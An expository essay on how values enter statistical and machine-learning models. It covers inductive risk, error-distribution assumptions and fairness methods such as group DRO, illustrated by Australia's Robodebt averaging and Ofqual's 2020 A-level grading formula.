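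But a claim that is safe enough is often useless. The formulas in the previous section put the 90-year-old's stay at 2, 8 or 14 days, and nobody can book home care for "some time between day 2 and day 14". Ward and Creel make the same objection, using the example of a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century. They also cite Rune Nyrup's point that scientists don't notice many of the value-laden choices they make, and so cannot hedge them all. For example, an analyst who doesn't know that scikit-learn applies a penalty by default will not mention it. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) likewise argues that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

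Ward and Creel still recommend hedging, for a political reason. If a claim depends on standards that many people don't share, hedging it can give them a reason they can assess. That is a good argument for printing "assumes a straight line after age 60" next to the forecast, even if the note doesn't make the forecast value-free.

### Science's own standards

In 1960, Isaac Levi replied to Rudner that accepting a hypothesis as true is different from acting on it. Scientists commit themselves to shared canons of inference, which set how much evidence is enough when the aim is to find the truth, so they need no further moral judgement for each hypothesis. On this view, the hospital may weigh lapsed bookings against blocked beds however it likes, but its analysts should choose the formula by the standards of statistics.

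Levi's position has practical advantages. It lets analysts who disagree about politics check each other's work. And an analyst who lengthened the forecasts to protect frail patients would mislead a bed manager who used them for something else. Douglas accepts part of Levi's position. She allows values to influence how much risk of error to tolerate, but not to count as evidence, and she agrees with Hempel that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it.

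It is unclear whether machine learning has standards that settle a modelling choice. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, uses Levi's phrase "canons of inductive inference" for the field's conventions about parameters, which algorithm suits which problem, and how to measure performance. These conventions often permit several options. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* acknowledges that deep-learning practice consists largely of trial and error with architectures whose inductive biases are poorly understood.

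Some of these conventions already include a weighting of harms. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision, of which 195 evaluated a model. Most of the common measures took little account of the kind of mistake a model made. Accuracy treats a missed illness the same as a false alarm, and average squared error treats a forecast three days too short the same as one three days too long. An analyst who uses average squared error to choose between the line and the curve is in effect setting A equal to B. That weighting may be reasonable, but the hospital's patients might reject it.

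Levi's reply works best for research with no foreseeable use. Douglas agrees that a physicist studying the coherence of atom beams doesn't need to think about social consequences. Findings that guide policy indirectly fall between that case and the hospital. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a prediction contest whose low scores suggested that people's life outcomes are hard to predict. If that conclusion is wrong, governments may pass up useful tools, whereas the opposite mistake would lead them to spend money on tools that don't work.

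Philosophers still disagree about whether science should be value-free. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that support for value-free science appears to have declined since 2000, but Stegenga still argues in *Bias in science can and must be exposed* that scientists should do all they can to keep politics and ethics out of their research.

### Three claims about developers' values

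The argument from inductive risk is about how developers ought to choose, so it doesn't show how they actually choose. People who criticise a model for its developers' values may be making any of three factual claims: that a choice has unequal effects, that it expresses what the developers care about, or that the developers made it because of those values.

An investigator can show unequal effects, whatever the developers thought or intended, by refitting the model with a plausible alternative assumption and recording whose forecasts or decisions change. At the hospital, that means running both formulas on the records of patients over 80 and comparing the results with what happened to those patients.

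Evidence that a modelling choice reflects a priority comes mostly from documents, such as the specification, the list of outcomes the team measured and the reasons they gave. If the hospital specified that the tool should minimise lost bed-days and set no target for safe discharge, the tool reflects the hospital's interest in bed availability. The choice is much weaker evidence of a priority if nobody wrote a specification and the team accepted the software's defaults.

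Motive is the hardest to establish, because it requires meeting minutes, emails or interviews showing that the developers knew of an alternative and rejected it because of their values. Rudner left the question of whether working scientists make such judgements to sociology and psychology, because it "cannot be settled from the armchair". Douglas observes that researchers usually take their level of statistical significance from tradition or from a software package. People who never noticed an option did not reject it because of their values, though they may have been careless.

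The Dow study is a case where the effect of a new classification is well documented but the motive for it is not. Pathologists have evaluated the study's slides of rat livers at least three times: for the original paper in 1978, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and at the request of the paper industry in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides. In 1990 the seven pathologists couldn't agree and decided by majority vote, and the state of Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation as a result. The paper industry stood to gain from a lower count, which may explain why it asked for the review, but not how any pathologist voted. Pathologists had also revised their categories for liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s.

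### What machine-learning research rewards

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the rise of a type of model changes the tests people use to judge it. One method may do better with a thousand examples and another with a million, so the result depends on how much data the test provides. Deep learning became dominant after a neural network succeeded in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which used a very large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers then increasingly compared methods in settings with plenty of data and computing power, where neural networks do best. An OpenAI chart that Dotan and Milli reproduce shows the computing power used for landmark results doubling about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards.

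Dotan and Milli argue that tests of this kind favour the centralisation of power, because few organisations can afford to compete, and work against privacy and environmental sustainability. Their conceptual argument, with one case study, makes a plausible case that the discipline's standards have unequal effects, but it does not show that researchers wanted those effects. Many probably adopted neural networks because they solved problems that other methods could not.

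*Automating Ambiguity* (Birhane, 2021) includes a more systematic study, conducted with colleagues. The team read more than 3,500 sentences from 100 highly cited papers and recorded which qualities the papers presented as good. The papers were published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Two people coded 40% of the sample, with a kappa of 0.61 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The team identified 67 values, of which performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) cites the study's 2021 preprint as finding that 87% of the papers presented performance as a value.

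This is direct evidence of what influential papers express, but weaker evidence of what their authors care about, because people write papers to persuade reviewers. A researcher who worries about patients may still lead with accuracy. A sample of highly cited conference papers also reveals little about a hospital analyst's priorities. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of study to abstracts from other subfields, but leaves for later work whether the values correlate with funding sources or the authors' seniority. Even a strong correlation with funding would be only a first step towards showing motive.

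### When chance makes the choice

Sometimes developers compare every harm they can think of and still have several equally good models. A random seed may then determine who gets a loan or a case manager. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an isolated arbitrary decision is not in itself wrong, except in special circumstances. If a lender can afford only one more loan and draws lots between two equally risky applicants, the loser has no better claim than the winner and can try another lender.

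Creel and Hellman argue that the moral problem is repetition. When many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, one person can lose many opportunities for no good reason. Suppose each of five lenders wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants. All five will refuse about one good applicant in 100,000 if their errors are independent, but one in ten if they share a model. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of a single lender would not reveal the difference.

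This defence of isolated arbitrary decisions applies only to models that are still tied after someone has compared their harms. The line and the curve are no longer tied once the hospital asks about home care. The defence is also weaker where people have nowhere else to go. For many prisoners in Singh and Castillo's Catalan study, the risk label would depend on which model someone picked, and a prisoner cannot ask another prison service for a second assessment.

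## How the assumed error distribution decides whom a model fits

When analysts assume a distribution for the noise, they weigh one patient's errors against another's, often before anyone has discussed harm. In maximum likelihood, that distribution determines how heavily the fit penalises an error of each size. The usual choice, a normal distribution, leads to squared error, which makes a model predict averages. When most patients are alike and a few are different, the average is close to the majority's values.

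### From the bell curve to squared error

Take the hospital's model, y = f(x; θ) + noise, and suppose the noise is normal with mean zero and the same variance σ² for every patient. The probability density of patient i's recorded value is then

p(yᵢ | xᵢ) = (1/√(2πσ²)) × exp(−(yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))² / (2σ²))

If the n patients are independent, the likelihood is the product of these terms. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving its maximum:

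log L(θ) = −(n/2) × log(2πσ²) − (1/(2σ²)) × Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ))²

The first term doesn't contain θ, and the second is the sum of squared errors with a minus sign in front, so maximizing the likelihood over θ means minimizing that sum, which is least squares. If the analyst replaced the constant variance with a separate variance σᵢ² for each patient, the formula would divide each squared error by 2σᵢ², and patients the analyst assumed to be noisier would count for less.

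The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. Its density is (1/(2b)) × exp(−|error|/b), where b sets the width. The same steps give

log L(θ) = −n × log(2b) − (1/b) × Σᵢ |yᵢ − f(xᵢ; θ)|

so maximum likelihood now minimises the sum of absolute errors. An error of 10 units counts ten times as much as an error of 1 unit, whereas under normal noise it counts a hundred times as much.

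The consequences below are the same for an analyst who uses least squares without assuming normal noise.

### One dose for two kinds of patient

Suppose 90 of a hospital's 100 patients need 10 units of a drug, the other 10 need 20 units, and nothing in the records distinguishes the two groups. A model using these records can only return one dose, d, for everybody.

Least squares minimises 0.9(d − 10)² + 0.1(20 − d)². Setting the derivative to zero gives 1.8(d − 10) = 0.2(20 − d), so d = 11, the mean. With absolute error, each unit above 10 increases the majority's contribution to the average error by 0.9 and reduces the minority's by only 0.1, so the best dose is 10, the median. A hospital could also minimise the error of whichever group is worse off, which gives a dose of 15, 5 units from what each group needs.

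| Objective | Dose | Error for the 90 | Error for the 10 | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least absolute error | 10 | none | 10 too little | 10 | 1.0 |
| Least squares | 11 | 1 too much | 9 too little | 9 | 1.8 |
| Least error for the worse-off group | 15 | 5 too much | 5 too little | 25 | 5.0 |

At a dose of 10, all the error falls on the minority. At 11, the minority, 10% of the patients, still accounts for 90% of the total squared error. At 15, the majority accounts for 90% of a much larger total. Each dose is the best by the score used to choose it, so we can't decide which to use by comparing scores.

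The three objectives also respond differently to the size of the minority. If 30 patients in 100 needed the higher dose, least squares would give a dose of 13. Least absolute error would stay at 10 until the minority reached half. Minimizing the error of the worse-off group would give 15 even if only one patient in a million needed 20.

That last dose also corresponds to an error distribution. Suppose the analyst assumes that all errors up to some unknown limit are equally likely and larger ones are impossible. The likelihood is highest when the limit is as small as the data allow, which puts the dose halfway between the extremes, at 15. This matches the last dose exactly only because everyone within a group has the same need; otherwise, the dose under this assumption would depend on the two most extreme patients. The estimate moves from 10 to 11 to 15 as the assumed distribution gives large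 errors less probability.

As with the home-care booking, the best dose depends on how errors affect patients. If the drug works whenever the dose is within 3 units of what a patient needs, doses of 10 and 11 each treat 90 patients, and a dose of 15 treats nobody. If a 5-unit error causes discomfort and a 9-unit error kills, a dose of 15 saves ten lives.

### Adding the missing group to the model

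An analyst who suspects two kinds of patient can add a latent variable z for the group. Suppose that individual needs scatter slightly around 10 and 20. The model becomes

p(y) = 0.9 × N(y; 10, s²) + 0.1 × N(y; 20, s²)

where N is the normal density and s² is the small variance within each group. Maximum likelihood can estimate the two centres and the shares from the recorded needs, without knowing who belongs to which group.

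A model with two groups describes the patients much better than a single normal curve. A normal curve with mean 11 and standard deviation 3 peaks at a dose that almost nobody needs, and gives a patient about a 1% chance of needing 18 units or more. The true figure is close to 10%, which the model with two groups matches.

But the expected value is

E[y] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11

If the prescribing software prints the expected value, every patient gets the same dose as before. Yacoby has students examine this problem and derive the expected value themselves (a later section covers the class).

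Patients benefit only if the hospital uses the output differently or collects new data. A doctor who sees both peaks knows that 11 units is a compromise, and might start at 10 and look for signs that a patient needs more. A blood test could also help. Suppose it is positive for 8 of the 10 patients who need 20 units and for 9 of the 90 who need 10. Of the 17 positive patients, 47% need the higher dose, so their expected need is 14.7 units. For the negative patients it is 10.2. Predicting these two values instead of 11 for everyone reduces the mean squared error from 9 to about 6.2.

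Ordinary least squares with the test result as an input would predict the same two averages, so the improvement in the average prediction comes from the test. The latent variable also shows that a patient with a positive result probably needs 10 or 20, not 14.7. The existence of two groups is an assumption, since a program set to find two groups will usually return two, even if the needs come from one lopsided distribution.

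### Training for the worst-off group

Researchers have also tried changing the objective. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, whose developers often don't know which group a user belongs to. In one example, which closely resembles the dose problem, 90% of users are at −1 and 10% are at 1. Least absolute error puts the estimate at about −1, while an estimate of 0 would treat both groups equally.

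Their method, a form of *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), protects anyone with a large error. It ignores losses below a threshold and penalises the square of any excess above it. If the developer knows a lower bound on the smallest group's share of users, no group's average loss can exceed the method's score, whoever is in the group.

Hashimoto and colleagues also worried about feedback. Users who get poor predictions tend to leave, so the next training set contains fewer people like them. In a simulation that began with two equal groups, training on average loss made one group's accuracy collapse after about 300 rounds in most runs, while the robust method held it at about 80%. The researchers then asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to retype tweets using an autocomplete system. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method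 raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5. The participants were copying assigned tweets, so the experiment is weaker evidence about people writing in their own dialect.

The team justifies the method with John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off as well off as possible, and acknowledges that it is open to the same objections as Rawls's principle, including that it is extremely averse to risk. In the dose example, one patient in a million could move everyone else to 15. The team also advises against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the largest errors may not be those who have suffered discrimination.

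Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, assumed that developers do know the groups in the training data. Their version, *group DRO*, solves

minimise over θ: the largest, over groups g, of the average loss in group g

The program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with large losses, then adjusts the model in proportion to those weights.

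They tested it on three tasks in which a misleading cue works for most examples. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a network classifies celebrities as blond or not blond, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men. In MultiNLI, a language model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

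| Task | Average accuracy, usual training | Average accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, usual training | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 77.7% |

Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, while accuracy in the worst group rose by 11 to 41 points. This is a far better trade-off than in the dose example, where protecting the minority raised the mean squared error from 9 to 25, because a photograph shows the bird as well as the background, so one network can classify both groups correctly. The hospital's records contain nothing that would let one model predict correctly for both groups.

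Changing the objective produced large gains only when the researchers also used a much stronger penalty on the weights or stopped training early. With standard settings, the networks fitted practically every training example, so even the worst group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had almost nothing to improve. On CelebA, these settings gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on new photographs with either objective.

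### What later tests found

A simpler alternative is to train the model on equal numbers of examples from every group. In the dose example, least squares on a balanced sample also gives 15. Giving the minority even more weight would make the model fit the majority worse than the minority. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) describes this effect more generally. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests, balanced sampling came close to group DRO on both image tasks, but on MultiNLI the worst group did slightly worse than under usual training.

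Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, compared the same three approaches on a filter that blocks harmful requests to image generators. When 99.5% of the training requests were in Standard American English, the filter wrongly blocked many harmless requests in other dialects. Worst-group accuracy was 84.6% with average loss, 90.8% with balanced sampling and 91.5% with group DRO. Kim and colleagues credit most of the gain to balanced sampling. But each figure is an average over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 16 to 20 points, which is too noisy to rank the methods. The clearer result is that the problem almost disappeared, even with average loss, once other dialects made up 1% of the training data. A language model wrote the dialect requests, so real speakers' requests may be harder to classify.

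Group DRO is less dependable when the rare group is tiny. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, applied it to image classifiers that had already learned a misleading cue. In eight of their nine settings, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images. They used the validation images, which were held out from training, to choose between versions of a model, and with only two per rare group that choice is close to guesswork. Group DRO lowered worst-group accuracy in one setting and raised it in the other eight, by 1 to 48 points.

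Group DRO also requires labels showing who is in which group, and developers seldom have them. In one test, Delzer and Bender used it to detect breast cancer in tissue images from two hospitals whose slides differed in colour. The method raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% when the group labels were correct, but lowered it to 38.6% when the labels came from an automatic clustering tool.

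Even with perfect labels, somebody has to choose the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that some ways of dividing the same data made group DRO fairer, while others lowered worst-group accuracy and widened the gap between the best and worst groups. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to a language model's practice problems, grouping them by difficulty so that easy ones don't dominate training. A group's makeup can also change after training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) describes a competing method whose worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by about 35% when the researchers changed the mix of people within the minority group.

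Results for language models are mixed. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO improved a 70-billion-parameter model but made three smaller ones worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Developers can limit how much group DRO worsens average performance. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies this idea to system prompts, the standing instructions given to a language model, and lets the average loss rise at most 0.5% above its minimum. In all five models tested, both average and worst-case quality were better than with no mitigation.

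The meaning of "worst-off" is also unclear. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that group DRO has problems when one group's outcomes are much noisier than another's. Suppose the variance of needs is 1 within the majority and 36 within the minority. The dose that equalises the two groups' mean squared errors is then 16.75 instead of 15. The majority gets a worse dose because of variation in the minority's needs that no single dose could remove.

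One way to avoid this is to minimise *regret*, the gap between a group's loss and the lowest loost it could have had from a model of its own. In the example, this brings the dose back to 15. But Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, show that minimising regret can also fail. They predicted workers' incomes in North Dakota from age, which is about ten times more useful for predicting non-white workers' incomes than white workers'. Minimising the largest regret gave the non-white group 82% of the improvement possible from using age, but made predictions for the white group worse than if the model had ignored age. They propose instead giving each group the same share of its possible improvement, which was 57% in this case. The choice between the two methods often matters, because in 73% of the 400 combinations of state, grouping and input they examined, one group clearly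 had more to gain than the other.

### How likely is a very large error?

The assumed distribution also tells a hospital how often to expect extreme cases. Compare the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tails shrink much more slowly, after rescaling the t to have the same variance. Under this t distribution, the chance of exceeding the mean by more than k standard deviations is

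1/2 − (1/π) × (arctan k + k/(1 + k²))

For k = 2 this is 2.0%, compared with 2.3% for the normal distribution, so the two are hard to distinguish by counting moderately extreme cases. For k = 5 it is about 1 in 620, compared with 1 in 3.5 million. A hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would expect about 16 such cases a year under the t distribution and one every 350 years under the normal. In Siriraj's paediatric wards, five standard deviations above the mean is a stay of about 88 days, less than a third of the longest stay there.

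Heavier tails make that forecast more realistic, but they also change whom the model fits. Under normal noise, a patient's influence on the estimate grows in proportion to the error, while under Laplace noise it is the same at any distance. Under the t distribution, it first grows and then fades, because the distribution allows for an occasional extreme value without a large shift in the estimate. In the dose example, t-distributed noise with a scale of one unit gives a dose of about 10.03. The assumption that would help the hospital plan for very long stays would therefore give the ten patients who need 20 units almost no influence on the dose.

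Statisticians developed heavy-tailed models partly to stop faulty records from distorting a fit. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their method does the reverse by concentrating on the cases with the largest errors, and a cluster of bad records can look just like a minority group. They left open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. If the ten records of 20 units are typing errors, the right dose is 10, and worst-group training would give all 100 patients 50% more than they need. If the records are correct, a dose of 10 gives ten patients half what they need. The numbers are identical in both cases, so someone has to check the patients' charts to find out which is true.

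## Assumed distributions in Robodebt and the 2020 A-level grades

A government that knows only a total or an average has to assume how the underlying amounts were spread across weeks or people. Australia's Robodebt scheme assumed how welfare recipients' yearly income was spread over the year. The conventional statistical model used to grade A-levels in England in 2020 assumed that each school's pupils would get much the same mix of grades as its earlier pupils.

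### A year's income in 26 equal parts

Australian welfare payments depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. Between 2015 and 2019, Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the average was higher, the scheme counted the difference as undeclared income and raised a debt.

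Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, A$26,000 in all, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The rule gives her an income of A$26,000/26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those 13. To see what that costs her, take a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With an income of A$1,000, she would be entitled to

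600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = A$150

so by this rule she received A$450 too much each time. Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of A$5,850, when in fact she owes nothing.

The average is correct, but she didn't earn A$1,000 in any fortnight, just as no patient in the dose example needed 11 units. The rule is accurate only for someone whose pay stays the same all year.

According to the Australian National University, Peter Whiteford, who studies social security there, found from government data that almost no recipients with earnings had completely stable ones while Robodebt was in force, and that many people received benefits for only part of a year. Since 1980, governments had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work, which tends to make income uneven. In 2017, two years before the scheme ended, Whiteford had warned about the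 averaging.

A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, later called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that the scheme had pushed vulnerable people further into debt and caused at least three suicides, according to *Australia agrees to record $528 million payout to victims* (RNZ/Reuters, 2025). In 2020 the government settled a class action on behalf of about 400,000 people. The settlement covered more than A$720 million in unlawfully claimed debts, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation. RNZ also reports that the scheme "recovered" A$1.76 billion, but this is probably the total it demanded, since it is more than twice the A$720 million.

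The claimants appealed after the inquiry uncovered new evidence, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The Federal Court approved this on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Gordon Legal, the law firm that administers the settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment instead will wait until at least mid-2028.

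Robodebt meets all three conditions for a harmful assumption. The inquiry documented the averaging, payslips would have produced different debts, and the damage is documented. The averaging did not cause all of that damage, because the scheme also demanded money without legal authority and with little or no human oversight. If officials had used the average only to choose cases to review, and had then asked employers for payslips, the same false assumption would mostly have wasted officials' time.

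### Pay that falls across two fortnights

Payslips don't always show which days someone worked, because a payslip also gives a total. *Miscalculation*, a briefing by Klapdor on the Australian Parliament's website, describes a related practice called *income apportionment*. Until December 2020, recipients had to report what they earned on the days of each benefit fortnight, but employers' pay periods often started on different days. When officials reviewed a case and couldn't tell which days someone had worked, they spread the pay evenly over days in two or more benefit fortnights, which the law did not permit.

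Under the simplified benefit, this can create a debt. Suppose a man's pay period falls half in one benefit fortnight and half in the next, and he earns A$2,000, all from shifts in the first half. He should get nothing for the first fortnight and the full A$600 for the second. If officials spread the pay evenly, they count A$1,000 in each fortnight and calculate that he was entitled to only A$150 for each, or A$300 in total, so he appears to owe A$300.

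The error can also favour the recipient. If the man had earned A$1,000 instead, the correct payments would be A$150 and A$600, or A$750 in total. Spreading the pay gives him an income of A$500 and a payment of A$400 in each fortnight, for a total of A$800, which is A$50 too much. Spreading makes no difference if his income stays between A$100 and A$1,300 in both fortnights, because each extra dollar then reduces his payment by 50 cents in either fortnight. The rule therefore does most harm to people who earn a lot in one fortnight and nothing in the next.

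Klapdor's example uses the benefit rules of March 2020 and produces an alleged overpayment of A$62.70 over four weeks. The individual errors may often be small, but officials used the method from at least 1991, and the Department of Social Services estimates that it could affect 5.3 million debts, held by 2.9 million people and worth A$4.3 billion. The method probably also affected many Robodebt cases that officials settled with payslips or bank statements.

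Nobody has worked out when or why the practice began. The department and the welfare agency learned of the problem only after questions in a Senate hearing in October 2020 and several tribunal decisions in early 2021. When officials later sampled old records, they could recalculate only a small proportion of the affected debts. Most of the recalculated debts were lower, and in a few cases the government owed the recipient money. In August 2025 the government announced a scheme to pay up to A$600 to people with affected debts from 2003 to 2020. It has also contacted some people whose criminal prosecutions the method affected.

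### Grades from a school's past results

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. They included A-levels, which pupils in England usually take at 18 and which universities use to select students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools for two judgements in each subject: the grade that each pupil would most likely have got, and a ranking of the pupils. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes how it turned these into results. For larger classes, it used the ranking but not the teachers' grades. The grades came from a formula:

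P = C + r(q − p)

P is the share of this year's class who should get a certain grade or higher. C is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or higher in the subject over the previous three years.

The rest of the formula adjusts for the strength of this year's class. Ofqual sorted pupils nationally into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams they take at 16, and counted how many in each band went on to get each A-level grade. In the formula, q is the share of this year's class that would reach the grade at those national rates, and p is the equivalent share for the school's earlier pupils. When this year's class has better GCSE results than earlier ones, q is larger than p and the school gets more high grades.

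The last term, r, shrinks the adjustment when GCSE records are missing. Ofqual calculated the share of pupils with records in the 2020 class and in the earlier ones, and used the lower share. If nobody had records, r was zero and the school's past results carried over unchanged.

In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's earlier pupils got an A*, the top grade. With q = 6.5%, p = 5.2% and r = 0.89, P is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%. In a class of 35, that is 2.8 pupils, so the three pupils whom the teachers ranked highest get an A*. Ofqual then adjusted the grade boundaries nationally, which could change the grades of pupils close to a boundary.

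### One outstanding pupil

Now take a school where nobody has got an A* in the subject for three years, so C is zero. This year's class has 25 pupils. One of them is in the top GCSE band, while the other 24, like all the earlier pupils, are in the fifth. In the subject Ofqual uses as its example, 36.1% of pupils in the top band got an A* nationally, and 0.5% of those in the fifth. If every pupil has GCSE records, r is 1 and

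q = (36.1 + 24 × 0.5)/25 = 1.9%

p = 0.5%

P = 0 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4%

One pupil is 4% of the class, so 1.4% is about a third of a pupil, which rounds to zero. Even if her teachers rank her first and assess her at A*, the outstanding pupil doesn't get an A* unless the national adjustment lifts her over the boundary.

She adds 36.1% − 0.5% = 35.6% of one A* to the total whether she has 20 classmates or 200, as long as the class is large enough for the formula to apply in full. Two pupils like her would add about 0.7 of an A*, which rounds up to one, and the pupil the teachers ranked higher would get it. In an ordinary year, both could have earned an A* in the exam, regardless of earlier pupils' results at their school.

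The formula also turned an average into a quota. Suppose that each of 25 pupils independently has a 4% chance of an A*. The expected number of A*s is one, but there is a 36% chance that nobody gets one and a 26% chance that two or more pupils do. Under Ofqual's method, a school with 25 pupils and P = 4% gets exactly one. When Ofqual tested the method on GCSE English language, schools' actual results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the method's predictions did.

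Quotas can also hurt pupils at the bottom of the ranking. FFT Education Datalab (2020), a group that analyses school data, examined one subject at a real but unnamed school. Over the previous three years, 12.5% of pupils in that subject had got an A* and nobody had got a U, the failing grade. For 2020, the expected share of A*s fell to 5.71% and that of Us rose to 2.3%. In a class of 27, 2.3% is about 0.6 of a pupil, and one pupil got a U.

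FFT Education Datalab also objected that the adjustment ignored how much a school's results usually exceed those predicted from its pupils' GCSEs. This criticism seems weaker. If a school regularly does better than the national rates, C already reflects that, and the formula uses the national rates only to measure how the intake has changed.

### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide when only a handful of pupils have taken a subject. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with a kind of average of this year's entry and the total entry over the previous three years:

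n = 1/(0.5/n₂₀₂₀ + 0.5/n_past)

If n was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, the formula applied in full. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − n)/10. For example, a class of 8 at a school with 24 earlier pupils had n = 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30% and the formula for 70%. If the outstanding pupil had been in a class of 4 at a school with 6 earlier pupils, n would have been 4.8 and she would have received the A* her teachers gave her.

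Because teachers' grades were generous on average, this exception favoured subjects with small classes. In Latin, about 72% of schools had classes small enough to use teachers' grades alone, compared with 9% in mathematics. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share who got an A or A* was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction in Latin and 0.4 points above it in mathematics. Ofqual had expected something like this and considered lowering everyone else's grades to keep the national total steady, but decided that this would be unfair to pupils in larger classes.

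Between 2019 and 2020, the share of A and A* grades also rose more at independent schools (by 4.7 points, to 48.6%) than at sixth-form and further-education colleges (by 0.3 points, to 20.8%). Changes across school types from 2018 to 2019 ranged only from a fall of 1.9 points to a rise of 0.8, although Ofqual describes differences like those in 2020 as normal. The small-class exception probably explains part of the gap, since independent schools tend to have smaller classes, but Ofqual's figures don't separate its effect.

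Teachers' judgements may explain some of it too. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* (Stratton, Zanin and Noden, 2021) found that, compared with earlier exam results, teachers' grades had risen slightly more at independent schools than elsewhere and somewhat less at sixth-form colleges. It also found that small classes had received marginally more generous grades. The exception therefore relied most heavily on teachers' grades where they were slightly more inflated.

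### How accurate the grades were

Ofqual tested its method by predicting the 2019 results from earlier years and comparing them with the grades pupils got. The share of exactly correct A-level grades ranged from 27% in Italian to 68% in history, and was 61% in mathematics. In 51 of 55 subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result, excluding schools with fewer than ten pupils in the subject. Ofqual points out that exam marking is imperfect too, and that the chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would give covers a similar range.

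That comparison is too favourable to the model. In the test, Ofqual ranked pupils by their real 2019 exam marks. In 2020 there were no exam marks, so teachers had to rank pupils themselves, and any mistakes they made would add to the errors. However, the test applied the formula even to tiny classes, which probably made the model look worse than it was in subjects such as Italian.

The tests also show model multiplicity. Ofqual compared 11 methods on A-level biology, and six were correct for between 65.3% and 66.4% of pupils. One of the six gave less weight to a school's past results when few pupils had taken the subject before. It was slightly more accurate than the chosen method in all four A-level subjects where Ofqual compared them. Ofqual rejected it partly because its errors were more closely related to schools' demographic make-up. That is a reasonable ground, but it involved a choice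 between values that could not be made from the accuracy scores.

Ofqual found no evidence that the final grades were biased against any demographic group. This finding is useful for judging averages, but it can't rule out errors for unusual individuals. If a boy at a weak school lost an A* and a similar boy at a strong school gained one, a comparison of boys with girls would not detect either error.

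Ofqual was worried about such pupils before it released the results. *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020* describes how its researchers searched for pupils whose GCSE results or teachers' grades were more than two standard deviations above those of others at their school, who ranked first or second in their class, and whose calculated grade differed from their teachers' grade. The search flagged 0.3% to 0.4% of entries, or roughly 2,300 to 2,600.

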